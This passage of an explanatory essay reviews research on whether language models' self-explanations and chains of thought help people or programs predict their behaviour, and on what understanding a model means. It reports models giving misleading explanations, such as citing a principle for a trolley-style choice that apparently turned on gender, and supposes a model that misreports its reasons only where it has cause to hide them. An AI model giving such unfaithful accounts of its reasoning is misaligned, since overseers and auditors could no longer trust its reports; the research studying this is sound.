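If a program predicts a model better with an explanation than without it, and the researchers have ruled out leakage, the explanation must contain information that the program can use. A person may not be able to use it, though. In the extreme case, the explanation is a complete list of the model's weights. A program could use them to run the model and predict every output, but a person could not do the same with millions of numbers. Pruthi and colleagues regard this as a loophole in automated tests and close it by allowing only explanations that people can read. But the furniture scores were also readable, and people still did 30 points worse than the program.

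The information that helps the simulator may not be about the target model. When Hong and Roth gave the prompted simulator one model's step-by-step reasoning, the simulator's exact-match accuracy in predicting that model's other answers rose by 24 points. Its accuracy rose by about 18 points when it used the same reasoning to predict different models. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the questions, which would help it predict any competent model.

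A program's success is also weaker evidence of understanding than a person's. The argument that prediction shows understanding assumes that the simulator is too limited to copy the model. A trained student model can have millions of weights and may succeed by becoming a rough copy of its teacher, which would show only that the teacher can be imitated.

Researchers can still use automated tests to choose which explanations to try on people first, as Chen, Johnson and colleagues do with theirs. Using the tests to rule out explanations is riskier. In ALMANACS, filtering with GPT-4 would have discarded the rationales that helped people predict hiring decisions.

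## Do language models' own explanations make them predictable?

A language model asked why it refused a loan will usually produce a fluent paragraph about missed payments. This self-explanation can be a chain of thought, which is reasoning the model writes before it answers, or a post-hoc justification, which it writes afterward. Either may be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers can't simply look up how a large network reached an answer, so they often test whether the explanation helps a simulator predict what the model will do next.

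Chen and colleagues ran an early test of this in 2023. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, because a BLT contains bacon and Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who reads this explanation would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when the researchers asked, it answered no.

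On factual yes-or-no questions, people who relied on explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred the model's next answer correctly about 80% of the time. Chains of thought did no better than post-hoc justifications, although the model writes a chain of thought before answering and might be expected to follow it. The explanations did carry some information, since the share of correct inferences fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had rejected.

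Chen and colleagues also had people rate how factually correct and coherent each explanation was. The ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01). Careless rating can't explain this result, because different raters' scores correlated at 0.39. The finding weakens the hope that training models to give explanations people like will also make the models easier to predict.

### Eighteen newer models

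The 80% figure is hard to interpret, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people would have done without the explanations. Mayne and colleagues included that baseline and tested 18 models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were leading models at the time of the experiments in January 2026. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of similar questions from each of seven datasets. A model might have to judge from a short description whether a patient has heart disease, or whether an employee will soon quit. In six of the datasets, the questions in each pair described two records from the dataset that differed in one or two features, such as age or education. The records were real in five of these datasets and synthetic in the other. Five language models served as simulators.

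Explanations from all 18 models helped simulators predict the models' answers. The simulators predicted between 64% and 75% of the answers without explanations, depending on the target model, and between 70% and 82% with them. The normalized gain ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations removed more than a third of the simulators' errors. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the lowest gain, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not consistently have higher gains. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest gain, while GPT-5.2 reached 35% and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 28%.

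The gain varied widely by topic. It was 43% for questions about diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma models made prediction worse, and one model's gain was −30%.

Explanations helped partly by making simulators less likely to predict changes that didn't happen. When the target model gave the same answer to both questions, simulators without explanations wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39% of cases, compared with 12 to 20% for simulators with explanations. But an explanation that confidently defends the first answer might make a simulator less likely to predict a change whether or not the explanation is true.

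### Does it matter whose explanation it is?

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any plausible explanation would work as well by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalized gains, averaged over the three strongest models in each family.

| Target models | With their own explanations | With other models' explanations |
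|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped predict its outputs more than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. The advantage was only about 2 to 4 percentage points, and other models' explanations produced around nine tenths of the gain. That shared gain may still be genuine, because two models may weigh a patient's symptoms in much the same way, which would make one model's explanation roughly true of the other.

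One case shows where the advantage comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in a junior, badly paid sales job would leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there less than two years, while Sonnet's emphasized that her pay and position were low for her age and education. The researchers then changed the case so that she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five simulators predicted both models' new answers correctly when given each model's own explanation, and got both wrong when given the other model's.

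Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have "privileged access" to themselves, meaning they can draw on internal information that outside observers lack. The swap can't establish this, because Sonnet was explaining its own answer, not trying to work out GPT-5.2's reasons. Unsurprisingly, its explanation fitted GPT-5.2 less well. A fairer comparison gives an outside observer the same evidence about the target model and asks it to describe that model.

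In *Would this change your answer?*, researchers trained each of two small models to predict its own behavior and, on the same kind of data, the other's. Each model's behavior was predicted as well by the other model as by itself. By contrast, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model was a better source than other models, including more capable ones, on questions about its own internal workings, such as how its answer depends on parts of the input. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that a model trained on fixed descriptions of its behavior came to describe its actual behavior better than those descriptions did, even though the behavior had since drifted.

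Two recent surveys describe mixed evidence on whether models have privileged access to their own workings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts two studies. In one, by Binder and colleagues, a model predicted its own behavior better than a second model trained on that behavior did. In the other, by Song and colleagues, models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable. An explanation can help a simulator either way, but without privileged access, a well-informed outsider could have written one just as good.

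### When every simulator is wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 5 to 15% of cases, most often with the smallest models. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. These rates may include cases that the simulators would have got wrong without the explanation, so the share of cases where the explanation caused the errors may be lower.

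In one case, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and GPT-5.2 has to choose who dies. If the car continues, it will hit a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside: two doctors, an executive and one other. If it swerves, it will kill four women with the same occupations who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that four people die either way, that keeping to the current path is "generally preferred over swerving", and that a car shouldn't deliberately hit pedestrians, even ones crossing illegally, when it could hit a barrier.

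The researchers then swapped the genders, putting the women in the car and the men on the crossing. Nothing in the explanation suggests this should matter, and all five simulators expected GPT-5.2 to continue again. It instead chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same, after appealing to a principle against actively causing harm.

Both models saved the women both times, so gender may have decided the choice instead of the stated principle. Chance could also explain the reversal, since each model answered each question only once and may have had no real preference. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2's answer described its choice as arbitrary. Telling these possibilities apart would require asking both versions many times. Even if the choice was random, the explanation was misleading because it attributed the choice to a principle.

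In a second case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000 in 1994, and gave her occupation as the main reason. When the description changed to a Black, divorced woman in the same job, it predicted that she earned less. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both changed at once, the case doesn't show which one mattered.

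In the income data as a whole, highly misleading explanations were no more common when race, sex or age changed than when they stayed the same, but they were about 1.6 times as common when education changed. These results don't support the idea that models mainly hide their use of sensitive attributes, though the examples above might suggest it. Mayne and colleagues therefore think models mostly have trouble putting into words how they use the complicated features that matter most to the task.

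### People gain confidence faster than accuracy

All the simulators in that study were programs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, a January 2026 paper by Hong and Roth, tested both programs and people as simulators, using yes-or-no questions of fact. The simulators saw a question and the target model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to an altered question, first without an explanation and then with one.

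Explanations raised a weaker language model's prediction accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The stronger model already predicted well without explanations, so it had less to gain. Post-hoc justifications were very slightly more useful than chains of thought. Part of these gains may come from how the test scored refusals to predict. Both models could decline to predict, and on one set of questions the weaker one scored only 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing. This suggests that declining counted as an error. If so, an explanation could raise the score just by making the model more willing to guess.

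The 28 human participants had to guess every time, and their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4% with explanations. That is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Reading an explanation may therefore make users much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate.

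The results also depended on how the researchers altered the questions. They used seven methods, three of which left the rewriting to a language model. The others made a specific kind of change:

- replacing a word with a related one, as in asking whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car instead of a car
- changing a quantity, from "all birds" to "some birds"
- adding a relevant fact to the question
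- reversing an assumption, for example by supposing that France had a president and no king.

Without explanations, people correctly predicted 82% of the answers after a change of quantity but only 36% after a reversed assumption. Explanations helped them most when the question included an added fact, by six points, and made no real difference when a language model had rewritten the question. Explanations generally helped the weaker judge most when a word had changed. They helped the stronger judge most after a few kinds of change, including changes of quantity, but could help it little with added facts because it could already predict most of those answers. A study that changed the questions in only one of these ways could have reached quite different conclusions about the same explanations.

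Participants also wrote down their reasons. They did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. For instance, one explanation mentioned a program that gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and a participant inferred that few students are guaranteed lunch at school. They did badly when a vivid detail distracted them. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly predicted that the model would call police work dangerous.

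### What kind of explanation helps?

In June 2026, Hong and Roth compared self-explanations with feature attributions put into words, such as the sentence in a passage that most influenced the model's answer. The simulator, GPT-5-mini, predicted three target models' answers to other questions about the same passage. The table gives the range of gains in exact-match accuracy.

| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
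|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Post-hoc justification | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words only | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A stiff template that quoted the influential sentence was much more useful than a fluent rewrite. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that pleasant explanations needn't be informative.

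The chains of thought performed best by a wide margin, partly because they gave the simulator information about the passage. In one case, the question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, but the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. Without an explanation, the simulator predicted that the target model would answer 1890. The target's chain of thought on the earlier question had noted that the passage doesn't mention an Eastern office, and with it the simulator correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. The chain of thought revealed that the question was a trap and that this model could detect it, but the fact that the question was a trap would help predict any competent model's answer.

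The ranking doesn't hold everywhere. Hong and Roth found almost no difference between chains of thought and post-hoc justifications in their January study, and Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen models' explanations to users were more helpful than their chains of thought. Those chains of thought averaged more than five times the length of the explanations, so the simulators may have had trouble finding the relevant part. The explanations were also written in response to a prompt for the most important factors.

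### Changing the story or changing the behavior

When a model's explanations don't match its behavior, training can make them match. *Self-CTRL* describes a method in which a model states a rule for how it handles some kind of request, separately responds to a request of that kind, and is rewarded when the rule and the response agree. The training can change the rule to fit the behavior, the behavior to fit the rule, or both.

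A test with coins illustrates the first option. The researchers trained a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own bias, and then asked it to state each coin's probability of heads. For half of the coins, the model had seen flips but had never been told the bias. For ten of these, which were left out of the agreement training, the R² between the stated probabilities and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. (An R² of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than stating the average every time.) So the model had learned to report tendencies in its own output that nobody had described to it.

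In the other test, Llama-3.1-8B stated rules about what it would refuse, and another language model used the rules to write new requests that Llama should refuse. At first Llama refused only 36% of them. After training that adjusted the rules, it refused 92% of the requests written from the new rules and still complied with nearly all requests the rules allowed. In a separate test on 400 borderline requests, the normalized gain from reading the rules rose from −9% to 81%.

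In one less reassuring example, a user wanted help picking out university applicants from minority backgrounds who "might struggle with the program's traditional values". The untrained model's rule prohibited promoting discrimination, but the model offered to help. After the rules had been adjusted, the model still complied, but its rule no longer covered discrimination and now listed things like instructions for making explosives and the home addresses of public figures. The new rule makes the model's behavior easier to predict, but it doesn't indicate why the model is willing to sort applicants this way.

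Training that adjusted the behavior had the opposite effect. The model kept a rule against discrimination and refused the request. On a standard set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time, down from 15%, though refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. This may be the better result for someone who wants a safe model, but it doesn't mean the model has become better at describing itself. If a bank says it ignores applicants' addresses when it doesn't, it can make the statement true by ignoring them from now on. The statement will then predict the bank's later decisions, but it will still have been false about the earlier ones.

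In the experiment, Llama's behavior moved only part of the way toward its rules. It refused 62% of the requests it should have refused under those rules, up from 36%. On the borderline requests, the normalized gain fell to −29% after training, which means simulators predicted the model better without its rules than with them.

Agreement is also easy when the rule is vague. Models in these experiments tended to drift toward principles such as "be safe", which are compatible with almost anything. The researchers countered this by requiring specific rules and having judges with conflicting ethical outlooks score the agreement. They didn't test the trained models on adversarial requests. They also expect the method to miss rare behavior, because the training can only reward agreement on behavior it samples.

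Hase and Potts train the chain of thought instead of a general rule. They add a cue to a question, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer. They then reward reasoning that cites the cue as an influence when it changed the answer, and doesn't when it had no effect. The model may keep deferring to professors as long as its reasoning includes this influence. If the reasoning leaves it out, the model rewrites the reasoning to mention the cue and trains on the rewritten version.

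This raised a score for detecting the cues' influence by about 35 points. On more varied counterfactual questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about two points, and the improvement didn't carry over to cues against an answer rather than for one. The models seem to have learned to report one kind of influence, which is useful for monitoring, without revealing much more about their reasoning in general.

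### Does a helpful explanation have to be faithful?

Mayne and colleagues present the normalized gain as a measure of faithfulness, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help readers predict the model's answers to similar questions. Such a measure is useful because there is no record of a model's true reasons to check an explanation against. The usual alternative is to plant a cue, as Hase and Potts do, and see whether the model's explanation mentions the cue when the model follows it. But newer models increasingly ignore such cues, which leaves no influence for their explanations to mention. A prediction test remains informative however capable the models become. It also resembles LIME, which chooses its weights to predict the model's outputs near one input.

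The principle is that faithful explanations help people predict a model, but the measure is valid only if the reverse also holds, that explanations which help are faithful. Suppose the bank's language model refuses everyone from branch 7 and explains each refusal by a missed payment. Nearly all customers of that branch have missed one, so the explanation will predict most decisions correctly even though payments play no part in them. Only unusual applicants, such as a branch 7 customer with a clean record, would show that the explanation is unfaithful. Mayne and colleagues took most of their test questions from real records to avoid absurd combinations, so such applicants are rare in their test too.

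A gain in prediction accuracy can still be evidence of faithfulness if faithful explanations help more than unfaithful ones. Comparing explanations with no explanation doesn't test this, because a well-informed but false explanation may also help. Swapping in another model's explanations is more relevant, because it compares the model's own explanations with plausible ones from a different model. The model's own explanations raise accuracy by a few percentage points more, which is real but limited evidence that they reflect something particular to the model.

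A faithful explanation can also score poorly on this measure. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete list of a model's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to a person trying to simulate the model. If GPT-5.2's statement that it had chosen arbitrarily was true, its explanation was faithful but still couldn't help anyone predict the next choice.

Some of the disagreement is about what "faithful" means. Chen and colleagues note that earlier studies usually measured faithfulness by training a program to predict a model's outputs from the model's explanations, and they treat simulatability as the special case in which a human does the predicting. If "faithful" means "predictive", then explanations that help predict outputs are faithful by definition. But people who worry about faithfulness usually want to know whether the stated reasons were the real ones, and this definition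 doesn't settle that. Hong and Roth say that their January results don't show that self-explanations are faithful, because an explanation can improve prediction while being a rationalization.

An explanation may also be true but incomplete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that any explanation in words compresses the process behind it, so a chain of thought that omits a cue is not necessarily false. It adds that a chain of thought can contain enough for an observer to reproduce the model's answer yet omit a cue that affected that answer. The omission may not matter to a loan applicant who wants to know what to change, but it matters a great deal to an auditor if the omitted cue was the applicant's race.

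Failed predictions are often more informative than successful ones. If an explanation clearly implies one answer and the model repeatedly gives another, the explanation must be wrong or lack something important. Success on average is weaker evidence, especially if the model has an incentive to misreport its reasons. The models in these tests had no obvious incentive to do so, and Mayne and colleagues say they don't know how far the results apply to models that do. Such a model could give explanations that predict its behavior in thousands of ordinary cases and mislead only in the few where it has a reason to hide the truth. Those few cases would hardly change its normalized gain.

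## Can you predict a model without understanding it?

The sufficiency claim fails if even one person can predict a model's outputs without understanding it, and it is easy to imagine such a person. Defenders can answer by adding three conditions from the original argument: the person must have inferred the rules, must be able to hold them in mind, and there must be few of them. These conditions handle only some cases well.

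### Tables and weights

Suppose the bank's application form has ten yes-or-no questions. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to fill it in, so a clerk with a table of the model's decision for each could predict every decision correctly with no idea why the model refuses people. *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2020) repeats a similar example from de Regt and Dieks, an oracle whose predictions are always right. They denied that the oracle was a scientific theory, because scientists also want to understand how the predictions come about.

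The defender can reply that the clerk has inferred nothing and that 1,024 rows aren't a short rule. This reply works, and it isn't arbitrary, because the argument for prediction tests was always about new inputs and a complete table already covers every input. Most models also have too many possible inputs for anyone to make such a table. For example, there are 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, possible black-and-white pictures of 20 by 20 pixels.

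*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives a separate reason to care about short rules. It follows the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld in connecting understanding with compression. On this view, we understand a set of observations if we have something more concise from which we could reproduce them or predict further ones. The bank's three rules compress its table of decisions. If the bank decided at random, nothing much shorter than the table would reproduce the decisions, and the clerk could still predict all of them from the table, although there would be no pattern to understand. But brevity isn't enough for understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original document and doesn't obviously help anyone understand it.

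A very patient person could also predict a neural network's output by calculating it by hand from the list of weights, which Chen and colleagues considered useless to a human simulator. If the network needs a million multiplications and each takes ten seconds, predicting one loan decision takes almost four months, but the prediction is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a complete record of this calculation the "straightforward explanation" and note that it is a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. They still think it is usually a bad explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Finding out whether a higher income would have helped the applicant would take another four months of calculation, whereas somebody who understood the model could give at least a rough answer straight away.

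The condition that the rules be short rightly excludes this person too. But the case is also a problem for critics who think that people who can only predict a model don't understand it because they don't know its mechanism. The patient person has reproduced every step of the mechanism exactly and still doesn't understand the model.

### The same outputs by another route

Suppose the outsider who studied the bank's past decisions has seen enough of them to infer all three rules. The bank's model is again a neural network with no rules inside it, which reaches the same decisions by adding up hundreds of small contributions. The outsider meets every condition, because she inferred the rules herself, there are only three, and they predict the decision on every possible applicant. But she would be wrong to think that the network checks for missed payments first and stops there if it finds one.

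A defender of the sufficiency claim can use Räz's distinction and rightly say that the person predicting the network's decisions understands the function it computes, though not its inner workings. Unlike someone who predicts storms from a barometer, she knows how the decision would change if the applicant's circumstances did, so she knows which facts about an applicant affect it. An applicant may not need to know anything else. But an engineer who wants to remove half of the network without changing its decisions would learn nothing from her rules about which half to keep. The defender's reply saves the sufficiency claim by limiting it to one kind of understanding.

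### Knowing the right answers

The hardest case for defenders of simulatability as a test is a person who can predict a model without having studied it. Anyone who can recognize an elephant can predict most of what a good image classifier will output for pictures of elephants. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) cites research in which image models relied more on texture than people do, for example recognizing elephants by their hide instead of their shape. Some models identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A person who assumes that these models rely on trunks or fins will usually predict their outputs correctly but be wrong about how they work.

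The defender's conditions don't help, because "the model gives the right answer" is a rule short enough for anyone to hold in mind, and people can infer it from a few dozen examples. The defender needs to reply by testing people on inputs that the model gets wrong, as Hase and Bansal did. If researchers edited a picture so that a cat had an elephant's skin, the person who goes by shape would expect "cat" and the model might well answer "elephant". This is a good reply for any model that makes enough mistakes.

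Some models make almost no mistakes. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, which is the arithmetic of clocks. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2. A person does this by adding and subtracting. The network instead learned to treat numbers as angles and combine them with trigonometric formulas, a strategy the researchers understood only in retrospect.

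A twelve-hour clock shows the idea, though the network's numbers went higher. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network never adds the angles directly. It works with their sines and cosines, using

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

which here gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The matching formula for the sine gives 0.87. The only hour whose angle has this cosine and this sine is 2, at 60°. The real network did this with several waves of different frequencies at once, which made the right answer stand out more clearly from its neighbors.

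If the network always answers correctly, no choice of inputs can distinguish someone who knows about the waves from someone who can only tell the time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a scheme by the neuroscientist David Marr that helps describe this difference. Marr distinguished three levels for analyzing a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why, the algorithmic level covers how it represents the information and the steps by which it transforms it, and the implementation level covers how the machine physically carries out those steps. In a neural network, the implementation level consists of multiplications with the weights and the hardware that performs them.

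Someone who can add hours on a clock knows what the network computes, Nanda and colleagues found the algorithm, and someone with the weights has the implementation. All of them can predict every output, though working it out from the weights by hand takes patience. For many purposes, knowing what the network computes is the most useful of the three. People who know that a pocket calculator adds can use it well without knowing about its circuits. But it would be odd to say that they understand how the calculator works, and a perfect score on a prediction test gives no reason to think they do.

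### Orbits and neurons

These cases are partly imaginary, but researchers have also found predictors that succeed without the principle one would expect them to have. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues simulated tens of millions of planetary orbits using Newton's laws and trained a transformer on them. The transformer predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. The researchers then trained it further to output the forces acting on the planets. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

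F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is the same number everywhere. The transformer's forces made no sense, and they implied a different law of gravity depending on which part of the data the researchers looked at. The essay concludes that the transformer had put together a patchwork of rules of thumb that worked for the solar systems it had seen, and compares this with the astronomers who followed Ptolemy. They predicted the planets' positions for a thousand years by adding circles to circles.

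The transformer may have contained something closer to Newton's law that the additional training failed to bring out. It had never needed forces to predict positions. Even if the essay's reading is correct, the defender can fairly reply that a patchwork spread over many weights isn't a short set of rules in someone's head. The result is a stronger objection to tests that replace the person with a trained program. If a model can predict the positions of planets without learning the law that produced their orbits, a student model may also be able to predict a teacher model's outputs without learning what produces them.

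It is also possible to predict how parts of a model behave without knowing the mechanism that produces the behavior. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI applied something very like a simulatability test to single neurons, the units of a network, each of which produces a number called its activation. They showed GPT-4 passages of text together with a neuron's activations in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to, then used the description to estimate the neuron's activations on text. The score measured how closely the estimates tracked the real values. Of 307,200 neurons, a little over 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

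Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested these descriptions later that year in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They checked whether a neuron was active when its description implied it should be, and changed activations to see whether the neuron affected the model's behavior as described. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described. A description can predict a neuron's activity well without showing what the model uses. For example, a neuron can be active whenever a text mentions a year while the model gets its information about years from somewhere else.

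Part of the trouble is that single neurons are a poor unit to describe. Sharkey and colleagues report that a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers now use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to look for "features", patterns that are usually spread over many neurons. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that this tool relies on assumptions, such as that only a few features are active at a time. Features also still need a causal test because, like neurons, they can have no effect on the model's output.

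### Predicting what happens inside

One remedy is to require an explanation to predict more than the outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, to meet four criteria. An explanation must be about the network itself, not a larger product that contains it. It must refer to things that really exist in the network, not convenient fictions. It must follow the causes step by step from input to output, without gaps. It must also be falsifiable, which usually means that evidence could show it to be wrong.

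They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. To be what they call explanatorily faithful, it must match the steps in between. Let xᵢ be the model's activations at layer i for some input, and let sᵢ be the activations that the explanation predicts there. The requirement is that

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ at every layer i

for the inputs in question. The outsider's three rules give the right outputs but imply nothing about the layers, so they are faithful only in the first sense. The explanation of modular addition in terms of waves is one that Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept as faithful in the second. They concede that other explanations in the field match the layers less well.

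The neuron descriptions show why matching activations isn't enough either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents something. Suppose researchers believe that a certain pattern in the bank's network represents a missed payment. They should be able to tell from the pattern whether an applicant has missed one. Erasing this information should make the network's decisions worse. If they copy the pattern from an applicant who missed a payment into the network while it processes someone with a clean record, the network should become more likely to treat that person as having missed one.

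The last condition leads to a prediction that could easily be wrong. An applicant with a clean record earns 40,000 and asks for 15,000, so the network approves the loan. If the researchers are right about the pattern, copying it into the network should change the approval to a refusal. If the network still approves the loan, either the pattern doesn't represent missed payments or the network also tracks them in another way. The outsider can't predict the result, because her rules don't include patterns.

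Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that if many such predictions succeed, the explanation is probably close to the truth. They adapt the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from true. Similarly, an explanation that was wrong about how the network works would be unlikely to keep predicting the activations at every layer. They add that the statistical tests researchers use may be much too weak to support this conclusion.

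The remedy extends the prediction test. Counterfactual simulation already tests whether people can predict what happens when someone changes the input, and a natural next step is to test whether they can predict what happens when someone changes the network. The reasoning is the same as in the argument for simulatability, where success on new cases is evidence of understanding because it would be hard to achieve in any other way. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding how a network makes decisions as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Under this definition, prediction is still one of the main tests, but correct predictions count only if they rest on knowledge of the mechanisms.

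However, the new test requires access to the activations, so researchers can't run it on a commercial model whose workings are secret. They can run an ordinary simulatability test on such a model because it requires only inputs and outputs. The new test also doesn't need a person, since a computer can compare sᵢ with xᵢ, and an explanation may pass even if no human could follow it. The complete record of the network's calculation would pass perfectly, because it contains every activation. The person with the weights could also work out the effect of any change to the network, though it would take another four months.

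The remedy therefore rules out the outsider with her three rules and the person who knows the right answers, both of whom pass under the defender's conditions. It rules out the people with the table and the weights only if they have no data on the inside of the network, so to exclude them the defender still needs the condition that the rules be short. In a test that combined the two, people would use a few rules they can hold in mind to predict how the outputs will change when researchers alter a particular part of the network. Passing it would be much better evidence of understanding than any score in the experiments with people so far, but it would also be much harder.

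### Can a false account give understanding?

Strictly requiring explanations to match a model's inner steps would rule out many that people receive, including LIME's. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this complaint against them the rationalization objection. Surrogate models like LIME's compute a different function from the original and sometimes give different outputs, so critics such as Boris Babic and colleagues conclude that they provide only "ersatz understanding".

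Fleisher accepts both facts about surrogates and denies that the conclusion follows, because successful scientific models have the same faults. The ideal gas law,

PV = nRT

relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its amount n and temperature T, with R a constant. It treats the molecules as if they took up almost no space and didn't attract one another, which is false of every real gas. Biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbors by using a model in which the bats reproduce asexually and their number is infinite. Few people would say that students learn nothing about gases or bats from these models.

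Deliberate falsehoods of this kind are called idealizations, and Fleisher describes three ways they help. They make a model simple enough to follow. They can mark a factor as unimportant by setting it to zero, as the gas law does with the attraction between molecules. And they can remove factors that do matter to make another easier to see, as the infinite population does with chance. He finds all three in LIME. Its weighted sum is simple, it grays out the parts of a picture that made little difference, and it considers only small changes to the input, which are the ones a loan applicant could realistically make.

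The comparison with the gas law is helpful, but it also shows that users need to know a surrogate's limits. Physicists know roughly when the law fails and what it leaves out, but the user of a surrogate often knows neither. Fleisher says that surrogates should earn trust as scientific models do, through accurate predictions and other virtues. He admits that current methods may often fall short, since LIME and SHAP can identify different features as important for the same decision. He claims only that a surrogate can in principle give understanding.

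It also matters which falsehoods the surrogate contains. A rule based on the branch code uses a factor that the bank's model ignores. LIME has some protection against this mistake because it edits the input and records how the model's output changes. If changing the branch code alone never changes the decision, the code should get a weight near zero. Fleisher himself insists that an explanation be true about what drove the decision, so a bank should tell an applicant that her income was too low only if that was the reason.

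Chirimuuta goes further and argues that in some sciences the false models give more understanding than the accurate ones. Her main example is the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. In the 1980s, neuroscientists predicted arm movements from a simple model in which each neuron has a preferred direction. If a neuron prefers the direction θᵢ and the person intends to move in the direction θ, its rate of firing is

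rᵢ = b + k cos(θ − θᵢ)

where b and k are constants. Each neuron in effect votes for its preferred direction, with a weight that depends on how fast it fires. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires strongly and one that prefers "left" fires moderately, the arm should move down and slightly to the left. Anyone can see this without calculating. The model is false in several ways, one being that it assumes all directions are equally common among the neurons. Neural networks now predict the movements better, but the scientists who build them can't describe how firing and movement are related.

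Chirimuuta found the same pattern in vision. Simple models predicted how cells respond to dots and bars of light but failed with natural scenes. A neural network trained on recordings of cells responding to random flicker predicted their responses to natural scenes fairly well, but it didn't help explain why the cells compute this function and not another. She doesn't expect better tools to remove the trade-off. Even if researchers could write out the network's equation, it would have too many terms for a person to see what follows from it. Some neuroscientists have suggested redefining understanding as the ability to predict and control, which is close to the identity claim. She rejects this proposal as merely changing the meaning of the word.

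Chirimuuta's argument refutes the idea that having an accurate predictor amounts to understanding. It is a weaker objection to simulatability, because the neuroscientist who runs the network isn't predicting anything herself. Chirimuuta adopts de Regt's standard, under which a model is intelligible if a person can see roughly what follows from it without an exact calculation, and that is itself an ability to predict. She describes a trade-off between a machine's accurate predictions and a person's rough ones, and a defender of short rules can agree with most of it.

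Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that Chirimuuta confuses how easy a model is to understand with how much it can teach us about the world. Scientists want to understand the brain, and a model is only a means to that end. In their example, a system's behavior depends on five factors. Bob predicts it by adding up two of them, which he does perfectly. Alice has a more accurate formula,

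0.8x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

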